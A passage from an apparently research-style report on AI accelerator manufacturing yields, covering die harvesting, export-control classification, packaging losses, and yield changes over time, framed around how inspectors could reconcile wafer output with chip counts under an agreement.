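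Harvesting and binning overlap because a maker with spare blocks can switch off the slowest working blocks as well as the defective ones. ServeTheHome describes AMD's extra compute units as a way to pick the best units on each die. This is consistent with AMD's own explanation, which cites both operating frequency and yield.

A maker can sell chips at different power ratings without having sorted its dies. AMD sells the MI350X with a limit of 1,000 watts and the MI355X with a limit of 1,400 watts. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI*, the MI355X is less than 10% faster on paper. AMD could reserve the better dies for one model, or it could use interchangeable dies in both and give each model different cooling and a different power limit. If the dies are interchangeable, the split between the two models depends only on what customers order, and a yield model cannot predict it.

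Nvidia's PCIe card is limited to 350 watts, half the SXM module's limit. The dies used in it aren't necessarily poor ones, because a card with so little power benefits from dies that run well at low voltage. Leaving 30 blocks unused also gives Nvidia more freedom to choose which blocks to keep.

### Cutting down working chips for export

Deliberate downgrading means switching off or slowing down working parts that the maker could have sold at full speed. The best-known cases are the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia developed for China in response to US export controls. Nvidia's 2022 papers on the GH100 describe only the SXM and PCIe versions, but a secondary source, Lynskey's lecture slides *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, lists the H800 and H20 as GH100 products. The slides put the H800 at 132 enabled blocks, the same as the H100 SXM, and the H20 at far fewer, with lower clock speeds. Lecture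 slides are weak evidence for a reconciliation, and an inspector would want Nvidia's own fuse settings for each model.

If Lynskey is right, nobody could distinguish an H800 from an H100 SXM by counting enabled blocks, but the two could differ in other ways that mattered under the US export rules at the time. The first version of the controls, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so a company could comply by slowing the links. A year later, the US government replaced those criteria with simpler ones based on performance, so a chip's legal category could change without any change to its silicon (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

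The version of entry 3A090 on the US control list published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's preliminary figures for the H100 SXM are 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, without the chip's shortcut for data with many zeros. Both give a TPP of 16,000. The H100 PCIe card has a TPP of 12,800. The strictest part of the entry starts at 4,800.

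The second criterion is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The area counts only dies with modern, non-planar transistors, but it includes blocks that the maker has switched off. Under the combined thresholds, the entry covers a data-centre chip based on one GH100 die unless its TPP is below 2,400, or 15% of the H100 SXM's. At full clock speed, the chip would need fewer than 20 enabled blocks to fall below that limit. Lower clocks would allow more, which fits Lynskey's description of the H20.

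The density rule favours large dies with many disabled blocks. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 on an 814 mm² die has a density of 2.8 and falls outside the entry. A 400 mm² die with the same TPP has a density of 5.75 and needs a licence for many destinations. An exporter therefore has a legal reason to use twice as much silicon as the product needs. An inspector who assumes that low-performance exports use little wafer capacity would badly underestimate how much they use.

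Classification can also depend on marketing, so two physically identical chips could be classified differently. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt from these two parts of the entry if its maker neither designed nor markets it for data centres.

The US rules use transistor count earlier, when a foundry or packaging company wants to export a chip that someone else designed. The company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre product. It can overcome the presumption with a performance statement from an approved or authorised designer. Alternatively, an eligible foundry or packaging company can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The company can estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into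 a square millimetre, or it can count them from the design file.

The GH100 has 80 billion transistors, and blowing fuses does not remove any. An H100 SXM, an H100 PCIe and any heavily restricted version of the die have the same transistor count and die area, but each has a different TPP. A foundry or an inspector can check transistor count and die area before anyone has decided which product a die will become, but the die has no rated performance until that decision is made.

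A January 2026 rule also limits the number of units exported. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the United States considers exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, as the H200 does. The exporter has to state how many units it has shipped to US customers, and shipments of that product to China and Macau may not exceed half that number. A model made only for China would have no US sales, so its allowance would be zero.

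Of these US controls, the 2026 rule comes closest to reconciling quantities, and its result depends on what counts as one product. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to sell a different chip under an old name. An independent US laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory can confirm how the chips perform as delivered, but whether the buyer could later restore disabled functions depends on how the maker disabled them.

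### Three ways to count one batch

Because one die can become several products, an agreement that limits "AI chips" has to choose what to count, such as dies, accelerators sold or computing power. The running example shows how these measures differ. A batch of 1,000 finished wafers has 63,000 dies, of which the maker accepts about 45,500. To exclude other losses, we assume that every accepted die ends up in a working accelerator.

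The table shows three product mixes from this batch. In the first, the maker sells every die as an H100 SXM. In the second, it sells 15,000 of them as PCIe cards. In the third, it sells those 15,000 as a restricted data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400. Computing power is in H100 SXM equivalents, based on peak performance.

| Product mix | Accepted dies | Accelerators sold | H100 SXM sold | Accelerators covered by entry 3A090 | Computing power |
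|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SXM | 45,500 | 45,500 | 45,500 | 45,500 | 45,500 |
| 30,500 SXM, 15,000 PCIe | 45,500 | 45,500 | 30,500 | 45,500 | 42,500 |
| 30,500 SXM, 15,000 restricted | 45,500 | 45,500 | 30,500 | 30,500 | 32,750 |

The number of dies and the number of accelerators are the same in every case. An inspector who compares the wafers with sales of the H100 SXM finds 15,000 chips missing in the second and third cases, although they all went to customers. An inspector who counts only controlled chips finds 15,000 missing in the third case but none in the second.

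The same number of dies can also make different numbers of accelerators. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies and its MI300A has six, so a stock of 24,000 such dies makes 3,000 MI300Xs or 4,000 MI300As. If AMD enables the same number of compute units per die and runs them at the same speed, the total computing power is equal. Under a cap on the number of accelerators, the MI300As would still count as a third more production.

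Computing power is closest to what most agreements are meant to limit, but the total depends on how performance is defined. An H100 PCIe has 86% of the enabled blocks of an SXM module and 80% of its peak performance. Nvidia reports that it reaches 65% of the SXM module's performance on a set of ten real applications. By these three measures, the 15,000 PCIe cards in the second case are equivalent to about 13,000, 12,000 or 9,750 SXM modules.

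Number formats add another ambiguity. AMD's MI355X performs about 10,100 trillion operations per second in both a 4-bit and a 6-bit format. Multiplying that rate by the number of bits gives 40,400 for 4 bits and 60,600 for 6 bits. But the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit formats gave the same result.

Silicon area can't substitute for a performance measure when products change, because a fixed conversion from wafers to computing power would be out of date after one product generation. In Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X*, AMD engineer Ramasamy Adaikkalavan explains how the company nearly doubled computing throughput in the same die area. The new compute die has 32 active units, down from 38, but each completes twice as many 8-bit operations per clock cycle.

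Dies are the best of the three units for comparing wafers with chips, because a maker's decisions about grades, power limits and export versions do not change how many accepted dies it has. An inspector could reconcile the dies first, then record which product each one became, and convert to computing power last. In the third case above, a comparison by model name shows a shortfall, but this method would show that 15,000 dies went into restricted chips.

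It would also show how much computing power the restrictions disable. At 15% of an H100 SXM's performance each, the 15,000 restricted chips count as 2,250 H100 equivalents. A buyer who removed the limits could gain up to 12,750 more. That is unlikely if the limits are set by fuses and easier if they are set in firmware, so the declared grade should come with a record of how the maker enforced it.

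The count of accepted dies still depends on the maker's own limit. If the maker added a grade for dies that had lost one cluster, it would accept about 1,500 more dies in the earlier example, raising the accepted share from 72% to almost 75%. An inspector could avoid this dependence by also counting rejected dies, if there were a way to check them, because the two groups total 63,000 whatever the maker decides to sell.

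## How many good dies are lost in packaging and final test?

A die that passes wafer test can still fail to reach a customer. The test may have missed a fault, the packaging plant may damage the die, or a faulty neighbour in the same package may make it unusable. With mature packaging processes, these losses probably come to a few per cent, far less than the losses on the wafer. They complicate a chip count because one bad part can cause nine good ones to be scrapped, and because the unit being counted changes from dies to accelerators at this stage.

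### What "known good" means

Packaging plants try to use only known good dies, which have passed enough tests for the maker to presume they work. Wafer testing can miss faults, however. The probe needles cannot easily deliver the full power a large AI die needs, or carry signals as fast as the finished package will. Many of the contacts that later connect the die to its memory are too small and too close together to probe one by one. Some faults appear only in a hot chip or after hours of use, and dicing can crack a die that worked during the test.

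Engineers call a bad die that passes a "test escape". Graening and colleagues describe a test by its fault coverage, which in their model is the share of bad dies that it catches. If Y is the true share of good dies and c is the coverage, then

share of dies that pass = 1 − c(1 − Y)

chance that a passing die is good = Y ÷ (1 − c(1 − Y))

In the running example, 44% of dies are flawless. If the product needs a flawless die and the test catches 95% of bad ones, a die that passes has a 94% chance of being good. If harvesting makes 72% of dies good enough, that chance rises to 98%, because fewer bad dies slip through. An accelerator with two logic dies needs both to work, which happens 89% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second.

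Tests can also reject working dies, either because a needle makes poor contact or because the maker has set a limit too strictly. These false rejects lower the number of accepted dies, while escapes raise it. Of the 63,000 dies on 1,000 finished wafers, about 45,500 are good enough with harvesting and 17,500 are not. If the test wrongly rejects 1% of the good dies and misses 5% of the bad ones, the plant loses 455 good dies and lets through 875 bad ones. It then records 45,920 accepted dies, 420 more than the number of good dies on the wafers.

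Bad dies that pass the wafer test are no longer counted once their packages fail. Good dies that fail the wafer test by mistake stay among the rejects unless the maker recovers them, which it can do by cleaning the probe needles and testing again.

Makers have no reason to catch every bad die before packaging, because testing costs money. Graening and colleagues modelled a processor made of 16 small dies placed side by side. In a process with many defects, the cheapest option was a test with 95% coverage, since a more thorough test cost more than it saved. The Poisson formula, applied to their assumptions, implies that more than a quarter of those assemblies would contain at least one bad die. With 50% coverage, the most expensive option, about 95% would.

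### Where a package can fail

In CoWoS-S, one version of the process, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC attaches the logic dies and HBM stacks while the interposer wafer is still whole, using tiny solder joints to connect each part to the wiring below. It then fills the gaps with resin to protect the joints, cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each one on a substrate. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for its two-die Blackwell packages, replaces most of the silicon with an organic layer and keeps small silicon bridges where neighbouring parts need dense wiring.

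Heat causes many of the failures. Silicon and the substrate expand by different amounts, so a hot package can bend and pull joints apart. SemiAnalysis describes how thermocompression bonding limits the bending. A machine presses down one die at a time and heats it from above, so the substrate stays cooler than it would if the whole assembly went through an oven. The technique also suits thin dies, which is why HBM makers use it.

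Packages have so many joints that even a very low failure rate per joint can reduce yield. Graening and colleagues calculate assembly yield by raising the yield of one joint to the power of the number of joints, then multiplying by the chance that every die is correctly aligned. With 100,000 joints (a round number for illustration), only about one joint in ten million can fail if 99% of packages are to have no failed joints. Spare connections ease this requirement, and HBM has some. For hybrid bonding, which joins very flat surfaces without solder, the model adds a term for dust, because silicon is so stiff that a tiny particle can keep the surfaces apart over a large area.

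The number of good dies a packaging failure wastes depends on when it happens. Feng and Ma separate three yields: making the interposer, attaching each die to it, and mounting the assembly on the substrate. Suppose these are 95%, 99.8% and 99%, and each package has a total of ten dies and memory stacks. For every 1,000 good packages, the plant then uses 1,085 interposers, 1,031 sets of dies and memory, and 1,010 substrates. Faulty interposers waste no dies because the plant can find the faults before it attaches anything. If the plant built the wiring around the dies instead, it would need about 1,085 sets of dies. Feng and Ma therefore favour attaching the dies last for packages with several dies.

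The options for repair also narrow as assembly proceeds:

| Stage | Typical fault | What the maker can do | What it loses otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | A faulty block or memory row | Use a spare row, switch off the block or test again | One die |
| Interposer test | Broken wiring | Choose another interposer | One interposer |
| Attaching dies and HBM | An open joint or a cracked die | Switch to a spare connection; removing a part is rarely practical once the resin has hardened | The interposer and everything on it |
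| Mounting on the substrate | Bending or an open joint | Very little | The whole package |
| Final test | An escaped fault, or a slow or power-hungry part | Test again, switch off another block, use spare memory rows or sell a lower grade | The whole package |

If a block fails at final test, after packaging, the maker can usually disable it and enable a spare, unless the maker has already disabled the spare permanently.

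### One bad part among ten

A package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks has ten parts that must all work. If each part has a 99% chance of working and assembly succeeds 98% of the time, the whole package works about 89% of the time (0.99¹⁰ × 0.98), even though no single part or step fails more than 2% of the time.

A plant that starts 10,000 of these packages finishes about 8,863 good ones. The 1,137 failed packages contain 2,274 logic dies, but only 200 of the 20,000 logic dies the plant used were bad. The plant therefore loses 2,074 good logic dies, about ten for every bad one, and about 8,300 good HBM stacks. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 60% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on AI chip components in 2025, so a bad logic die can waste memory worth more than the die.

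This arithmetic assumes that bad parts occur independently. With 800 bad HBM stacks among 80,000, about 770 packages would contain at least one bad stack. But if all the bad stacks came from a few deliveries, and the plant filled each package from a single delivery, they could end up in only 100 packages. Clustering therefore raises packaging yield, as it raises yield on a wafer.

In this example, about 740 of the 1,137 failed packages have two working logic dies and sound connections, and fail only because of their memory. If the maker can disable the bad stack, such a package might still run with less memory and lower performance. Failed packages, like rejected dies, might therefore be usable as accelerators until the factory destroys them.

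Testing between steps reduces the waste. Graening and colleagues compared their 16 side-by-side dies with 16 stacked dies, where the plant adds a die only if the stack below it works. The stacked version had a better yield and lower scrap costs. In an HBM stack of eight memory dies that each have a 1% chance of being bad, testing after every addition wastes about half as many good dies as testing only the completed stack. A CoWoS plant that attaches all ten parts before its next test cannot save any of them this way.

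An inspector can also check the count against the memory supply without knowing the packaging yield, because each fully assembled package uses two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, whether it later passes or fails. If 20,000 logic dies but only 60,000 HBM stacks entered assembly, the plant could have completed only 7,500 packages, using 15,000 dies, and would have to account for the other 5,000.

### What the public figures show

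Epoch AI assumes packaging yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, which its model applies to Nvidia's H100 generation and to accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon. It assumes lower yields for CoWoS-L because the process is newer and more complex, although a mask change had resolved early problems by late 2024. Epoch AI based these estimates for 2024 and 2025 on public specifications, analysts' work and press reports, not on disclosures by TSMC or the chip designers.

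If all 45,500 accepted dies in the running example go into single-die accelerators, a packaging yield of 95% gives 43,225 accelerators and a yield of 99% gives 45,045. This difference of 1,820 is less than a quarter of the 8,000-die difference that came from not knowing how much of the die is vulnerable to fatal defects.

TSMC executives have given higher figures for newer and larger packages. They measure package size in reticles, or full lithography fields, and 5.5 reticles is about 4,700 mm². In May 2026, a TSMC vice president said that yields at this size exceeded 98%, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026). In August, another vice president, Jun He, said that yields were consistently above 98% for several AI customers' products and reached 99% for some, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99%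 Yield* (2026).

Both executives were promoting their company's process, and the press reports do not define yield. TSMC could leave out packages that fail because a customer supplied a faulty HBM stack. It could also measure yield either before or after retesting. If 5% of packages fail at first and three-fifths of those pass a second test, yield is 95% before retesting and 98% after. If TSMC's 98% does include every failure, the parts must be much better than in the earlier example, because even with perfect assembly, a ten-part package could reach 98% only if no more than about one part in 500 were bad.

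The figures also come without product names, so they cannot be assigned to Nvidia's Blackwell or its successor, Rubin, and they do not separate out failures in HBM4, the memory used with Rubin. Even within one product, an average may hide differences. In UDN's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same August speech, He says that packages larger than three reticles interact much more with the circuit board and the cooling system. He adds that the process is harder to control when customers buy boards from several suppliers, because the materials respond differently to heat and stress. TSMC has to validate the process again for each supplier.

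Chang and Chao report a yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's competing technology. An analyst cited by TrendForce describes the 90% as a validation yield, which comes from proving the technology and may differ from the yield in mass production. He expects going from 90% to 98% to be far harder than reaching 90%. Intel would have to eliminate four out of five of the remaining failures.

*TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) quotes another analyst, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who lists yield risk and high scrap costs among the drawbacks of CoWoS. The article gives no yield figure. Shah's complaint is compatible with TSMC's 98% yield because each failure is expensive. Epoch AI puts the component cost of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at $3,480. At a 98% yield, making a million H200s would mean scrapping about 20,000 packages,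 with components worth roughly $70 million.

The worst reported failures involve Rubin Ultra, a planned package with four logic dies. Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* relays unconfirmed reports that the package bent too much for some dies to make full contact with the substrate. *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相! 180層CoWoS-Lの歪曲トラブルと、急造ラックNVL576に透ける苦肉の策* (Ohara, 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that two rounds of prototypes failed to work and that Nvidia abandoned the original design. If so, wafers went into a product that yielded no accelerators, and an inspector would need to keep them separate from normal production. *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026) describes an early CoWoS crisis over thin interposers, when yield was 0%, which TSMC overcame with its customer Xilinx.

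Larger packages will also need better parts. TSMC (2026) plans to start making a 14-reticle package in 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If 99% of parts were good and 98% of assemblies succeeded, only 72% of these 30-part packages would work. Even with perfect assembly, getting 98% of packages to work would require no more than about one bad part in 1,500.

### When two dies make one accelerator

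Converting a die count into an accelerator count requires knowing the exact model, because the number of dies per accelerator can vary within a generation. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* reports that Nvidia planned only two-die designs for the Blackwell 200 series but both one-die and two-die versions for the 300 series.

"GPU" (graphics processing unit, the usual name for Nvidia's accelerators) can mean either a die or a package. Hardwareluxx counts dies when it describes a Rubin package as two GPUs with eight HBM4 stacks. Ohara's figure of 72 Blackwells in Nvidia's NVL72 rack is a count of packages. The number in a product name doesn't reliably show which is meant. Ohara lists two systems called NVL576. The later one links eight racks of 72 Rubin accelerators, so it has 576 packages but 1,152 dies. The earlier one had 288 Rubin Ultras, which fits the name only if each counts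 as two GPUs, although Ohara gives Rubin Ultra four dies.

Confusing dies with packages can double or halve a count. The invented factory at the start accepted 45,600 dies and assembled them into 22,800 two-die packages, of which 21,660 passed, containing 43,320 dies. If the company reports 43,320 "GPUs" and an inspector takes them for packaged accelerators, the factory appears to have made twice as many as its wafers could supply. If the company reports 21,660 packages and the inspector takes them for dies, half of the expected dies appear to be missing.

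A dishonest company could exploit the ambiguity by diverting half of its finished packages and reporting the 21,660 dies in the remaining 10,830 as "GPUs". The reported count would match what an inspector expecting 21,660 accelerators was looking for.

Converting dies to accelerators is harder when products contain different numbers of dies. If a quarter of the packages have one die and the rest have two, the average is 1.75, and 43,320 dies correspond to about 24,750 accelerators. A declaration therefore needs to include the number of packages of each model and the number of logic dies per package.

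A yield figure can apply to a whole package or to a single die. A packaging yield of 95% already covers the whole package, so applying it once for each of two dies would wrongly give about 90%. For the 22,800 packages in the example, that mistake would lower the expected output to about 20,580 and hide a shortfall of more than 1,000 accelerators. A 98% chance that a die is good, however, must be squared for a two-die package.

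Some good dies may also be held until a suitable match is available. UDN's *台積電5.5倍光罩CoWoS量產 良率最高99%、2029年挑戰14倍* reports that TSMC can use algorithms to match dies with suitable characteristics, so that performance is more consistent from package to package. A good die without a match adds to the die bank, and an inspector should count it as stock rather than as a packaging loss.

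## Why does yield change over time?

A chip's yield usually rises as engineers learn why dies fail. But it can fall within a day if a bad chemical reaches the production line or an earthquake shakes the factory. So even if an inspector measures a yield accurately and writes it into an agreement, the figure may be badly wrong a year later.

### How factories learn

Engineers call the gradual improvement in yield "yield learning". When a new process or chip enters production, many of its failures are systematic, meaning one cause keeps producing the same fault. A pattern too fine to print reliably may fail at the same spot on die after die, or a badly adjusted machine may spoil the same ring of dies on every wafer. Engineers compare the test maps of many wafers to find these repeated faults, and a single correction can then remove a fault from all later wafers.

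Random defects take longer to reduce because they come from many small sources, and each cleaner machine or purer chemical removes only a few of them. Suppose a systematic fault ruins 30% of the dies in the running example, and the density of random defects is 0.157 per square centimetre. With harvesting, 60% of dies would be usable despite the random defects, but the systematic fault cuts that to 42%. Correcting the fault raises the yield to 60% at once. To reach 72%, the factory then has to cut random defects by more than a third, to 0.1 per square centimetre.

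Chipmakers learn faster when they make more wafers and more kinds of chip, according to a TSMC presentation covered in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. Rare faults turn up sooner when output is larger, and different designs test different parts of the process. Lessons also carry over between generations. WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* describes TSMC's 10 nm generation as short-lived and used largely for yield learning. TSMC says this helped it reduce defects in the next generation, 7 nm, faster than in any earlier one, until the improvement levelled off.

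### What TSMC has published

TSMC calls its 7 nm and 5 nm generations N7 and N5. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported that N7 had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after volume production began. In August 2020, N5 was at 0.10 to 0.11, and TSMC expected it to fall below 0.10 the next quarter. N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same point in its development. Cutress suggested this was partly because N5 made more use of extreme ultraviolet light, which can print in one step what otherwise takes four, leaving fewer chances to damage the wafer.

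These small differences matter for a large die. In the running example with harvesting, lowering the defect density from 0.11 to 0.09 raises the accepted share from 70% to 75%, which adds about 3,000 dies per 1,000 wafers.

Recent public statements about N3 and N2, the 3 nm and 2 nm generations, are much less useful because they give no defect density and mention N3 mainly as a baseline for N2. In April 2025, TSMC said that N2, then two quarters from mass production, had fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same stage. The comparison with N5 is unclear because Tom's Hardware also describes the N2 curve as starting above N5's and then closely following N3's. A year later, TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

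In the latest statement, from 15 October 2026, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says that N2 has been in volume production with good yield since the fourth quarter of 2025 (UDN, *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量*). An inspector cannot calculate a number of dies from "good yield". SemiWiki, an industry website, is similarly vague. It credits TSMC with consistent improvements in yield and defect density, even for chips larger than 500 mm², which include the H100's die.

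### Blackwell's low yield in 2024

A new chip can have a low yield even on a well-established process. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 uses a process in the N5 family, according to Epoch AI, and TSMC had been making N5 chips in volume since 2020. But a fault in the B200's own design lowered its initial yield, and an outsider who estimated that yield from N5's defect density would have missed it.

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and planned to ship it in the second quarter. In early August, the news site The Information reported a design flaw, according to Fortune (2024), and other reports predicted a delay of three months or more. On 28 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress wrote in Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), a regulatory filing, that the company had changed the Blackwell GPU mask "to improve production yield". She added that Nvidia had shipped customer samples in the second quarter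 and would start increasing production in the fourth quarter of its financial year, which ended in January 2025.

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. The lithography machine projects this pattern repeatedly across each wafer, so a fault in it recurs on every wafer until the factory replaces the mask. The filing does not specify which layers Nvidia changed or what was wrong with them. On the same day, chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that the change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary", according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*. The new masks therefore changed how reliably TSMC could make the chip without changing its intended functions.

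Huang was more direct in October. *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) quotes him as saying that the chip worked but a design flaw "caused the yield to be low", which was "100% Nvidia's fault". He credited TSMC with helping Nvidia recover and dismissed reports of tension between the companies as "fake news".

Sources differ on where the chips failed. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* places the flaw in the processor die and reports that TSMC found it late. Epoch AI links the mask change to CoWoS-L packaging. Most of the loss would probably appear at wafer test if the flaw was in the die, but only after packaging if it was in the packaging. Nvidia's statements give no yield before or after the change, so outsiders cannot work out how many chips were lost to the flaw.

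Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of the scale. In its August filing, Nvidia attributes a fall in profit margin mainly to provisions for "low-yielding Blackwell material" and a larger share of new products. The Next Platform, citing Nvidia's quarterly report, puts the writedown at $908 million, primarily for Blackwell. At Epoch AI's median price of $18,500 per wafer for the 4 nm version of N5, that sum would cover about 49,000 logic wafers. The real number was probably lower, since the writedown also covered other products and may have included memory or packaging. A writedown also only lowers the value of inventory in the accounts, so the dies may still exist and some may work.

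Volume production roughly followed the revised schedule. Nvidia released Blackwell in early December 2024, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia reports strong Q4, prepares for new AI GPUs*. In February 2025, Huang said Nvidia had "successfully ramped up the massive-scale production" of Blackwell systems (Nvidia, 2025). Kress put Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending in January at $11.0 billion and called Blackwell the fastest product ramp in the company's history, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia strong Q4, outlook eases AI infrastructure spending fears for now*. In August, she had forecast "several billion dollars" in Blackwell revenue for that quarter.

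After the mask change, wafers for the same product fall into two groups with different yields. New masks cannot repair a wafer that has already passed the affected layers, so wafers with the old pattern can keep coming off the line for weeks after the fix. To count the chips, an inspector would need to know which masks TSMC used for each batch.

### Contamination and earthquakes

On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, had contaminated 12 and 16 nm wafers at Fab 14B, one of its factories in Taiwan. TSMC (2019) explained that a component of the batch had been treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer that harmed the wafers. The company noticed only when the wafers "deviated from normal yield". It then decided to scrap more wafers than it had first estimated.

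TSMC confirmed the cost but did not give the number of wafers. It expected the incident to cut first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and planned to make up the scrapped wafers, and the revenue, in the second quarter. According to its 2019 annual report, it later booked a loss of NT$3.4 billion, which is the cost charged to the accounts rather than the delayed sales.

Press estimates of the number of wafers lost rose from 10,000 to almost 30,000, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC reveals details on Fab 14B production incident, estimates considerable losses*. Even the higher estimate looks too low. If 30,000 wafers were worth $550 million, each would have sold for over $18,000, about what Epoch AI assumes for the much more advanced 4 nm wafers of 2024 and 2025. At half that price, which may still be too high for 12 and 16 nm wafers in 2019, the loss would have been about 60,000 wafers.

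The second event was a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage to its factories, but the earthquake and its aftershocks forced it to scrap "a certain number of wafers in process". The company estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or about $161 million at the Taipei Times (2025) exchange rate. It expected first-quarter revenue to be near the bottom of its forecast range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion, but left its full-year forecast unchanged.

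The wafer counts again come only from the press. SemiMedia's *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (2025) attributes its figure to the company, but TSMC's statement of 10 February contains no count. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report based on supply-chain sources. That report gives 25,000 to 30,000 damaged wafers at Fab 18, which makes 3 nm and 5 nm chips, and over 30,000 unusable wafers at the older Fab 14. The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of about three. TSMC's financial loss does not show which total is right, because it is net of insurance and may include damage to equipment.

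If the Fab 18 estimate is right, the damaged wafers were about 4% of the 686,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates TSMC supplied at 3 nm and 5 nm that quarter. The share could be much higher for a single product if many of its wafers were in vulnerable machines at the time. The low and high ends of the Fab 18 estimate differ by 5,000 wafers, which would hold more than 200,000 acceptable dies in the running example.

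Such losses are not especially rare. TSMC also booked a loss of NT$2.6 billion from a computer virus that disrupted its machines in August 2018, and its 2024 annual report records a loss of about NT$3 billion from earthquakes in the second quarter of that year.

### When the allowance is out of date

An allowance based on last year's yield becomes too generous as production improves and too strict after an accident. In the running example, 1,000 finished wafers carry 63,000 dies. Suppose an agreement assumes the current die yield of 60%, and the yield rises to 72% over the following year. The inspector still expects 37,800 accepted dies, but the factory now makes 45,360, or 20% more.

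| Situation | Assumed yield | Actual yield | Expected dies | Actual dies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement starts | 60% | 60% | 37,800 | 37,800 | None |
| Yield improves, allowance unchanged | 60% | 72% | 37,800 | 45,360 | 20% too many |
| Inspector updates the allowance | 72% | 72% | 45,360 | 45,360 | None |
| A contaminated batch lowers yield | 72% | 60% | 45,360 | 37,800 | 17% too few |

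In the second row, a dishonest factory could remove 7,560 working dies, one in six, and still declare exactly the number the inspector expects. In the last row, an honest factory has 7,560 fewer working dies than the inspector expects, so it appears to have diverted them.

Updating the allowance more often reduces the error from steadily rising yield. If yield rises by one percentage point a month, an allowance fixed for the year is too low by 10% of expected output on average, and by 20% at the end of the year. If the inspector resets it to the current yield every quarter, the average error falls to about 2%. Updates do little to account for accidents, so an inspector has to treat these as separate events and count the scrapped wafers, which should still be available to examine if possible.

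The allowance also has to match the period when the factory made the wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold. With yield rising by one percentage point a month, an inspector who applied today's yield to chips sold today would expect about 3% too many chips.

A company's average yield can fall even as the yield of each process rises, if production shifts to a newer process with a lower yield. This shift can be quick. N2 grew from 3% of TSMC's sales to 8% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Suppose a factory makes 90% of its dies on an old process that yields 80% and the rest on a new one that yields 60%, so the average is 78%. If the new process grows to 40% of the dies while both yields improve by two points, the average falls to 74%. An inspector who saw only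 the average could mistake the drop for diversion.

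## How well can outsiders estimate yield?

The big chip companies do not publish die yields for their AI chips, so outsiders have to work from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. An inspector inside a factory, by contrast, can measure yield again whenever it changes.

TSMC comes closest to publishing a wafer count. Each quarter it reports the share of its wafer revenue from each process generation, and 3 nm accounted for 28% in the last quarter of 2025. It does not disclose its packaging capacity, and it gives defect densities only occasionally. Nvidia and AMD report sales by business segment, not by accelerator. They also report the value of their raw materials, unfinished work and finished goods, but these totals cover all their products. Google and Amazon reveal even less, because partners arrange the manufacturing and packaging of their chips, so unfinished chips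 do not appear in Google's or Amazon's accounts.

### From sales back to wafers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a model published in 2026, combines this fragmentary evidence into quarterly estimates for 2024 and 2025. It estimates how much of the world's advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an assumed price per wafer. TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion, which at $20,000 a wafer means about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which would give 471,000 wafers at the lowest price and 364,000 at the highest. It then scales the result up to include other manufacturers, assuming TSMC has about 90% of world capacity.

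On the demand side, Epoch AI starts from its own estimates of how many accelerators each company sold and runs the factory's balance in reverse:

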